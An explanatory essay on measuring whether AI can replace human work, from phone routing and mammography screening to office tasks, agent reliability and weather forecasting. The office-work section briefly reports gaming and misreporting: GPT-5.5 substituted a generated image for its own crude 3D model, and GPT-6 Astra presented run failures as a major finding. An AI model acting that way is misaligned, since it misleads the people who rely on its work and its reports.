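calls needed = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.02 ÷ 0.002² ≈ 52,500

That is about a month's traffic. Reviewers can also skip every call on which the AI and the clerk chose the same office, since both were right or both were wrong. That leaves at most about 1,600 calls to listen to. The method measures only the difference between the AI's and the clerk's error rates, so it would miss a dangerous mistake that both make. The silent AI also benefits from the clerk's follow-up questions. If a caller mumbles "it's about the thing outside", the clerk patiently asks what they mean, and the AI hears the answer.

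Only live use can show whether the AI asks good questions of its own and whether callers hang up on it. A staged handover limits the harm, because at 1% of traffic the AI takes about 16 calls a day, and the city can stop if something goes badly wrong. The city should compare the AI with the clerks during the same weeks, in case winter calls are harder.

Random assignment removes that problem, because the two groups of callers then differ only by chance and by who answered. The city should randomize by phone number rather than by call, so that a misrouted caller who rings back stays in the same group. It should also count every call the AI passes to a person as part of the AI's group.

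These methods work best in sequence. The city could start with recordings, run the AI silently for a month, and then randomise 10% of callers to it. At that share, the AI would receive 16,500 calls in a little over three months. The city can also choose callers at random for each later increase, which makes the staged handover a trial.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Medicine has gone furthest with randomised comparisons. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of MASAI, a Swedish trial that enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and randomly assigned them to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the standard practice. In the other group, an AI system sorted the mammograms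 by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These include cancers the readers missed. Counting them is a better test than counting cancers found at screening, because a reader can find more cancers just by flagging more of the tiny growths that would never have caused trouble.

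| Outcome | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (mostly larger than 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers outside the least aggressive subtype | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

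The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the AI group's interval cancer rate could be up to 1.2 times the control group's. The AI-supported method narrowly passed, with an observed ratio of 0.88 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The confidence interval was wide despite the trial's size because only about 175 of the more than 100,000 women had interval cancers.

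The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant and held across age groups and breast densities, but only for invasive cancers, not for those still confined to the ducts. However, the percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, while about 82 and 93 appeared later. Screening therefore found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared there afterwards. Random assignment should have given both groups similar numbers of cancers, so most of the surplus must be cancers that the AI helped to find years early, which is the purpose of screening, or cancers that would never have harmed the woman. If early detection explains the surplus, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group at the next round of screening.

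MASAI supports dropping the second reading for most women. In an earlier report from the trial, in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that the number of readings fell by 44%. The trial does not show that AI can replace radiologists, because a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. A trial of full replacement would need a group of women whose low-risk mammograms no radiologist read. The single reader in MASAI may have caught errors that would have been missed in such a group.

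The trial also took place in one country, with one AI product, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. A hospital with less experienced radiologists might gain more from the AI, or might follow its mistakes more often. The results came out more than three years after the last woman joined, so a hospital that buys a newer version of the AI has only indirect evidence about it.

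Even so, this is much better evidence than most buyers of AI have, because the researchers fixed the margin in advance, chose an outcome that matters to patients, and waited two years to measure it.

### AI against professionals in office work

For office work, researchers have mostly compared AI's finished products with people's. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. They represent over 6,000 hours of paid work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human graders compare an AI agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

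The best rate was 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, it had risen to 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the margin of error on the 41.3% is about 6 points either way, so the improvement since July is too large to be due to chance.

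A client who gave Fable 5.2 every project would get worse work than the professional's on nearly six in ten. A second professional wouldn't score 100% either, because two equally good designers doing the same job would each be judged at least as good as the other only somewhat more than half the time, unless the graders called most pairs a tie. A buyer would need a second professional's work on the same projects to know how far Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% falls below that of the people it might replace.

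How long a job takes a person is a poor guide to whether an AI can do it. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the index did not fall for projects that took people longer. Agents finished some coding and digital art jobs that take people hours in minutes, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. An employer therefore can't assume that short tasks are safe to hand over first.

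The center also tried to save money by having an AI do the grading. It adjusted the AI judge until its scores matched those of human graders on older models, then used it on newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and people accepted 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering it from its own 3D model, which was crude and untextured. A grader had to open the 3D model to notice. The judge still ranked the systems in nearly the right order, so it could help a buyer choose between candidates. But it would be dangerous to rely on it to decide whether the winner is good enough. For the same reason, the city should have people check the transfers.

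In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work, including designing graphics, planning research and analysing data centers. Each model made one attempt without help, with a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it.

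A partial score can mislead. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their text limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a major finding about the models' abilities. Much of the work may have been sound, but anyone who relied on the conclusion would have been wrong.

The November round tested newer models, with much the same outcome. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a buyer who relied on benchmarks would have missed this 17-point difference on actual work. In research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempts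 and preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason not to let them grade the work.

These studies are small. Even if a model fails all 11 tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could be as high as 24%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. The task selection is also biased against the models. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops each task once an AI masters it is useful for finding what is left for people to do, but it understates how much of the job the AI can do.

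The two sets of results are reasonably consistent. The best agent matches a professional on many self-contained projects, but it does not yet meet one demanding employer's full standard unless a person checks and corrects it. An employer who wants to replace a whole job needs evidence of how the agent performs against a full standard like this, preferably from the employer's own work.

### Employers who changed their minds

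The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, admitting it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the jobs. The bank had misjudged how much work remained for people, though the case doesn't show that the bot gave bad answers. A few months of parallel running with all 45 staff in place would probably have revealed how much work remained.

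Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had better figures but still partly reversed its decision. In February 2024, it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in the first month, did the work of 700 agents and matched them on customer satisfaction. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much focus on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, though the assistant kept doing most of the work. The comparison had covered only one month, and the assistant probably handled easier chats than the agents did. Satisfaction scores also don't reflect wrong answers that customers discover weeks later.

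Companies that replace staff without trouble rarely make the news, so these cases don't indicate how often replacement fails. They do show that a company can decide to cut jobs before it has the evidence to support that decision. The invented city could avoid that by keeping its clerks' posts open until the randomised trial has finished and the AI has worked through at least one storm.

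## Testing whether the system gives the same result every time

A trial that gives the AI each task once measures its average success rate, but doesn't show whether it would succeed on the same tasks again. Suppose two systems each succeed on 90% of attempts. System A has a 90% chance of success on every task, while System B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. To tell them apart, a tester can run every task k times and measure *all-of-k success*, the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed. With eight attempts per task, System A would be expected to score 43% (0.9⁸) and System B 90%.

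| Share of tasks on which | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt succeeds | 90% | 90% |
| At least one of eight attempts succeeds | Almost 100% | 90% |
| All eight attempts succeed | 43% | 90% |

Like the phone system that misroutes only school-meals calls, System B is easier to supervise because a person can take over the tasks it can't do instead of checking every output. This advantage depends on System B's failures having something recognisable in common.

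Repetition can reduce System A's errors, but System B would give the same wrong answer each time. If System A makes three attempts and goes with the majority, its success rate rises to 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2%. On the invented phone line, the same method would cut purely random misroutings from 2% of calls to about 0.12%, or roughly 700 a year. Voting takes three times as much computing, and it suits a choice between offices better than an action such as paying a refund, which the system can't safely carry out three times.

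Real agents are a mixture of the two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Where the variation comes from

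Most language models choose each word, or part of a word, partly at random from a list of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always chooses the most likely one. Changing the setting is free, but it can lower the quality of the answers, and suppliers of reasoning models often don't let customers change it.

Some variation remains at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its output may differ too.

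*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He et al., Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that a model gave 80 different answers when asked the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero. The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the server's load, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, their improved version took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26. A city that rents a model over the internet can't make this change itself and would have to ask the supplier.

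Callers also describe the same problem in different words. The city can reduce the effect of this by having the AI fill in a short form (subject, address, urgency) and choosing the office based on the form, although the AI can still fill it in wrongly. Connected tools add more variation when a search returns new results or an office changes its number. Using a frozen copy of the directory removes this variation during a test, but the live line needs the current directory.

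Full repeatability can also leave some callers worse off. If the AI misroutes a caller at random, the caller will probably reach the right office on the second try, but a perfectly repeatable AI would send a caller who repeats the same words to the same wrong office every time.

### The Princeton study of agent reliability

The most thorough study of this problem, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, divides reliability into four dimensions and twelve measures. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

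| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| Consistency | Resources | Steadiness of cost, time and number of calls to other software |
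| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with simulated software faults ÷ normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats ÷ normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a success has a higher confidence score than a failure |
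| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rules |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, on tasks with a violation |

Rabanser and colleagues give an agent an outcome consistency score of 1 on a task if it succeeds on all five runs or fails on all five. Four successes score (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, and three score 0.04. Their overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

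The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it. They also reworded the instructions, injected faults into 20% of calls to other software, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

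Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks that they had completed on another run. They tended to use the same types of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled software faults well, but some did much worse when researchers reworded a request.

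### Does the finding hold for newer models?

The team publishes its latest scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. In late November 2026, the newest models listed there were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from April or May. The finding holds for these models, which were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors but whose reliability rose more slowly. On GAIA, neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than the model before it. The tracker has no results for later models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so it doesn't show whether they have closed the gap.

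The team also corrected two mistakes. Agents had been able to find GAIA's answers in a file and on websites, and the researchers have now blocked this. The original formula for outcome consistency, still shown in a March 2026 copy of Princeton's *Methodology*, gave zero to any task on which the five runs didn't all agree. The scores of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in *New Paper* were in effect the shares of tasks with five matching results. This measure is harsher than the team intended, but a buyer may find it easier to understand than the corrected one, on which agents score between 0.55 and 0.87.

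### Criticism of the measures

An outside reviewer on PREreview, a research-review site, objects to weighting the dimensions equally because a bank and a research assistant need different things. The reviewer also doubts that agents can report their own confidence or that an AI judge can assess harm, and asks whether some of the measures overlap. The objection to equal weights matters most to a buyer, because two-ninths of the overall score depends on how much an agent's cost and route to an answer vary, which is of no concern to a caller who reaches the right office.

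The comparison with accuracy also depends on the scale. The lowest-ranked agent on the tracker has 16.7% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.69, while the top one has 74.6% and 0.87. The raw scores show a much smaller gain in reliability than in accuracy, but the two are closer when measured by the shortfall from a perfect score, which fell by 58% for reliability and 70% for accuracy. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score and had little room to rise, because it was already close to its maximum for most agents. The lack of progress on GAIA between one generation and the next is stronger evidence for the study's conclusion, because it doesn't depend on this choice of scale.

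Outcome consistency isn't fully separate from accuracy either. The tracker's least accurate agent has the fifth-highest consistency score, mostly because it fails the same tasks every time. A phone system that routes 98% of calls correctly would score at least (2 × 0.98 − 1)², or 0.92, even if its errors were completely random. The measure can distinguish consistent from inconsistent agents when they succeed half the time, but it is little use for judging a system accurate enough for the city to buy.

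Some of the variation may come from the tests rather than the agents. Websites can change between runs of GAIA, and the language model that plays the customer in τ-bench can respond differently each time. With only 26 tasks, each one makes up nearly 4% of the result.

Rabanser and colleagues also raise the objection that reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They reply that high-stakes work without supervision would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. This reply works for calls about gas leaks, but the city already accepts a 2% error rate from its staff on parking permit calls. It could accept the same rate from an AI, even if nobody could predict which calls would go wrong.

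### How much shorter the tasks get

METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert takes to do it. It fits a curve to each agent's results to estimate the task length at which the agent would succeed 50% or 80% of the time. For GPT-5, those lengths were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cut the task length by a factor of about five and a half.

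METR's curve makes it possible to estimate what a stricter requirement would do:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b × ln(50% length ÷ task length)

Here p is the required success rate, and GPT-5's two figures give b ≈ 0.8.

| Required success rate | Length of task GPT-5 could do |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | About 9 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 99% | About half a minute (extrapolated) |

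METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks and one faulty task could distort the result. The extrapolation is also shaky because Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. GPT-5's 80% length of 25 minutes falls in that range, so a slightly weaker agent could have a much shorter one.

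Newer models can do far longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in METR's November 2026 update, models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, with that length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR has found similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates. If the work week is a 50% figure, and the ratio between GPT-5's task lengths at those two rates still holds, the 40-hour task length would fall to about seven hours at 80% success.

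Time horizon estimates are very uncertain for long tasks. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's January 2026 task set included 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that plausible errors in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though they hardly affect the doubling time.

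The drop appears to be steeper in real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the task length at 80% success. Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, compared with 26.7 hours in a benchmark-based estimate. Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed as described, which lower the success rate at every length. But METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a buyer should expect worse results on ordinary work.

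An AI's reliability depends on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. A clerk handles a phone call in only three minutes, but the city wants about 98% of calls to go to the right office, and it can find out whether an AI meets that standard only by testing it on calls.

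### Whether the AI knows when it is likely to be wrong

An AI is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its results, so that it is right on 80% of the calls to which it gives a confidence of 80%. This determines which calls the city can safely refer to a person. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 of the invented line's calls:

| AI's stated confidence | Calls | Misrouted | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
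| 99% | 8,500 | 51 | 99.4% |
| 95% | 1,000 | 60 | 94% |
| 80% | 500 | 90 | 82% |

If the city again refers ordinary calls with more than a 10% chance of going wrong, staff get the 500 calls in the last row, which contain 90 of the 201 errors. An overconfident AI that gave those calls a score of 95% would refer none of them to staff.

As well as being calibrated, the AI must *discriminate*, giving lower scores to the calls it gets wrong. An AI that gave every call a score of 98% and was right 98% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores couldn't be used to choose which calls to refer to a person. Referring 500 of them would catch only about ten errors.

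Poor discrimination is the more serious fault, because the city can correct poor calibration itself. If calls scored at 95% are right 82% of the time, the city can treat a score of 95% as meaning 82%. It can't correct poor discrimination this way, because the scores don't contain enough information to separate right calls from wrong ones.

Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had become better calibrated. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA. The tracker's discrimination scores range from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Its most accurate agent, which got 80% of tasks right, has a Brier score of 0.81 on the study's scale, where higher is better. It would have scored 0.84 by reporting 80% confidence on every task.

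These scores come from asking the agent how it did. The city could instead run the AI several times on each call and refer the calls on which its answers differ. This would catch many random errors but miss calls that the AI gets wrong the same way every time.

The scores can't replace the human check on urgent calls. By the rule of three, the city would need about 3,000 urgent calls scored at 99.9% or more, with no errors, to show that such scores are justified, and it gets only about that many urgent calls of any score in half a year.

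### People are inconsistent too

In *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, Jackson, Frederick and colleagues (2017) had 49 US pathologists examine the same 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. When the reference diagnosis was invasive cancer, the pathologists gave the same diagnosis both times in 92% of cases. For atypia, abnormal cells that aren't cancer but raise the risk of it, they did so in only 53% of cases. Two different pathologists agreed on the atypia cases 43% of the time.

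People doing office work can also be inconsistent. For *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-Based Estimates of Software Development Effort* (2007), Grimstad and Jørgensen asked seven software professionals to estimate how long 60 tasks would take. Six of the tasks came up twice over three months, and the two estimates differed by 71% on average.

Buyers should therefore judge an AI by whether it changes its answer more often than the staff do, rather than reject it merely because it sometimes does. Both human studies covered work that depends heavily on judgement. Clerks choosing between city offices would probably agree much more often, so the city has to measure how often its own clerks agree.

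### A test for the phone line

The invented city selects 3,000 recorded calls for which reviewers have already agreed on the right office. A clerk other than the one who took the call listens to each recording and chooses an office, which takes about 150 hours in all. Suppose the two clerks choose different offices for 90 calls, or 3%.

The AI then routes every recording eight times, with the settings it will use on the live line. The city uses a frozen copy of the directory and spreads the attempts over busy and quiet hours, because server load can affect the results. The city tests rewordings separately so that it can tell which kind of variation caused a failure.

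| What the city measures | Pass rule |
|---|---|
| How often two attempts at the same call lead to different offices | At most 1 percentage point above the clerks' rate, at the upper 95% confidence limit |
| Whether low confidence picks out the errors | The tenth of calls with the lowest scores contains at least half of the misroutings |
| Urgent calls: 600 more recordings, 30 attempts each | No pass mark; any kind of call that goes dangerously wrong even once goes straight to a person |

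An AI with a disagreement rate of 2% would comfortably pass the first rule. If it instead misrouted a random 2% of calls on each attempt, it would fail, because two attempts would differ on about 3.9% of calls. An AI that always misroutes the same 2% would pass because its attempts never disagree, so the city also reports all-of-eight success and lists the calls that fail every time to identify which subjects to give back to the staff.

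The confidence rule is less precise because 3,000 calls contain only about 60 misroutings. The AI in the calibration table would pass because about 60% of its errors are in the lowest-scoring tenth.

Urgent calls need more attempts because a fault that appears one time in ten is easy to miss. Eight attempts would reveal it only 57% of the time, while 30 would reveal it 96%. But the 18,000 attempts still cover only 600 different calls, so they can't replace a larger sample of calls.

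If the AI fails only the disagreement rule, the city can ask the supplier to have it process each call three times and use the majority answer, then repeat the test. If the errors are random, the disagreement rate should fall from 3.9% to about 0.2%.

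## Testing performance when conditions change

Replaying recorded calls shows how an AI performs under conditions the city controls. On the live line, the callers, offices and weather change, and the AI may handle some changes better than the staff and others much worse. Five kinds of change need separate tests.

| Change | Example on the invented phone line |
|---|---|
| New kinds of input | Many callers from a new housing estate speak a dialect that was rare in the training data |
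| A changed relation between input and correct answer | The city moves noise complaints from the police to the environment office |
| Faults in sensors or tools | The directory returns last year's numbers |
| Unusual load | A storm brings five times the usual number of calls |
| Events beyond anything in the training data | The dam above the city starts to leak |

Statisticians call new kinds of input *covariate shift* and a change in the correct response to the same input *concept drift*. The two need different remedies. If callers start using a new dialect, the old training examples are still correct and the vendor can add more. But if another office takes over noise complaints, the old examples of those calls become wrong. The AI will keep routing them to the police with full confidence, and a detector of unfamiliar calls won't catch the errors because the calls sound the same as before.

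Weather forecasters face concept drift whenever they upgrade a model, because the same forecast may now correspond to a different amount of rain on the ground. At each upgrade, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts recalibrates the software that refines its rainfall forecasts (ECMWF, 2026).

### Comparing declines

The main rule is to put the AI and the people or system it would replace through the same change and compare how much the performance of each declines. Testing only the AI is not very informative, because even if its errors double in a storm, the staff's errors might triple.

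Suppose the phone line gets 20,000 of its 600,000 calls on the two or three worst storm days of the year. Suppose also that, in each kind of weather, the AI's misroutings are as likely to be dangerous as the staff's.

| | Staff | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted on ordinary days (580,000 calls) | 11,020 (1.9%) | 8,700 (1.5%) |
| Misrouted on storm days (20,000 calls) | 980 (4.9%) | 2,400 (12%) |
| Misrouted over the year | 12,000 (2%) | 11,100 (1.85%) |
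| Dangerously misrouted on ordinary days | 40 | 32 |
| Dangerously misrouted on storm days | 20 | 49 |
| Dangerously misrouted over the year | 60 | 81 |

The AI makes 900 fewer misroutings a year than the staff, but 21 more dangerous ones. This is because a storm adds 10.5 percentage points to the AI's error rate and 3 to the staff's, and storms are when people ring about gas leaks and fallen power lines. If staff took over on storm days, the line would have 9,680 misroutings a year, 52 of them dangerous, which is better than either could do alone.

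The city should still compare the error rates themselves. An AI whose error rate rose from 0.5% to 2% in a storm would make four times as many errors per call, but still fewer than staff whose rate rose from 1.9% to 4.9%. A steep decline matters mainly because the AI could do worse than staff in conditions harsher than those tested.

ECMWF made this kind of comparison before upgrading its physics-based model in May 2026. Physics-based models calculate the weather from equations for the movement of air, heat and water, while AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather. But most AI models start each forecast from an *analysis*, an estimate of the current weather that a physics-based model helps to produce. The upgrade changed that analysis and therefore the AI models' inputs.

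*Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) describes a two-month trial of the new analysis. The physics-based model's errors fell. Two AI models, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, did about as well as before, while GraphCast, Aurora and ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, got worse. Those three had received extra training on ECMWF's recent data, which improved their forecasts but made them more sensitive to the exact analysis. The comparison somewhat favours the physics-based model, since ECMWF designed the upgrade to improve it. Still, any organisation whose AI uses an older system's output can expect similar trouble when it improves the older system.

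ECMWF stopped running the four outside models and retrained AIFS with five months of data from the new version. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that some errors in Arctic surface temperature, measured against the analysis, were still 30% larger than before the upgrade. When compared with observations, however, the version of AIFS that produces a range of forecasts was still generally better in the Arctic than the upgraded physics-based model.

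### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Record-breaking weather allows large-scale tests of AI models on events beyond their training data. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared three AI models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026.

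The researchers divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, the period they used as the models' training data. They counted any value beyond those limits in 2020 as a record, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so there were fewer separate events than records.

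Over all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all three AI models forecast wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time up to ten days, and its advantage was largest in the first few days.

The AI models mostly underestimated how extreme the records were, forecasting heat records too cool, cold records too warm and wind records too weak. They also forecast too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, reaching several degrees for the largest margins. HRES's temperature errors hardly grew with the margin, though it slightly underestimated record winds.

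Zhang and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each model's two-day forecasts of records and the records that occurred, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Records | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Cold | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Wind | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The AI models' forecasts matched one another better than they matched the weather, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.64 for heat. A second AI model of this kind would therefore be a poor check on the first.

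HRES also did better in 2018, the other year with suitable data, and across seasons and climate zones. The main comparison checked the AI models against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that they had trained on, but checked HRES against ECMWF's analysis. When the researchers also checked versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the analysis, HRES still did better.

### Why models trained on the past may forecast too few records

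Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to poor extrapolation. The equations in a physics-based model still hold when weather breaks a record, but a neural network has learned only from the range of weather in its training data. The AI models behaved as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in that data.

The training objective may be a simpler explanation for part of the shortfall. Developers typically train such models to minimise the average squared error, which makes the average of the possible outcomes the best forecast. Suppose that on Monday, 38°C and 42°C are equally likely for Wednesday. A forecast of 40°C has a squared error of 4 either way, while a forecast of 42°C has an average squared error of 8, so the model learns to forecast 40°C. If the old record is 41°C, a test restricted to record days includes only the Wednesdays that reached 42°C, and the model's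 forecast is two degrees too low on all of them. HRES runs a single physical simulation, which may reach 42°C. The test counts that forecast as correct when the weather also reaches 42°C, but excludes the days when it reaches only 38°C.

A test that includes only disasters rewards whoever predicts disasters most often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by also selecting cases in which a model had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better, but several research groups have since argued that the comparison was unfair.

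### The replies

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, examined the same three AI models' forecasts for 2020. They converted each model's forecasts into probabilities, based on the weather that had followed similar forecasts. For example, if forecasts of 40°C are often followed by 42°C, a forecast of 40°C is treated as a warning of a possible record. Judged this way, GraphCast beat HRES on every type of record at every lead time. The conversion used outcomes from the test year, so the results show the best a forecaster could do with the model. Someone reading only the raw forecast would still see too low a temperature.

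The researcher Leonardo Olivetti points out in Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, that the three models were also an "older generation" by the time the study appeared. Each produces a single forecast, whereas newer models produce an *ensemble*, a set of possible outcomes.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of Google's newer AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts for 2022. Three days ahead, squared errors in the probability of a heat record were 24% lower for WeatherNext 2 and 21% lower for WeatherGen than for the physics-based ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of observed heat records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

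However, weather services usually correct physics-based forecasts for known errors before issuing them, so the uncorrected model is a weaker comparator than the forecasts people receive. After a simple statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble missed only 9% to 16% of records in this way, about the same share as the AI models. The correction also reduced the squared errors in the record probabilities by 14%, which narrowed the AI models' lead on that measure but didn't eliminate it.

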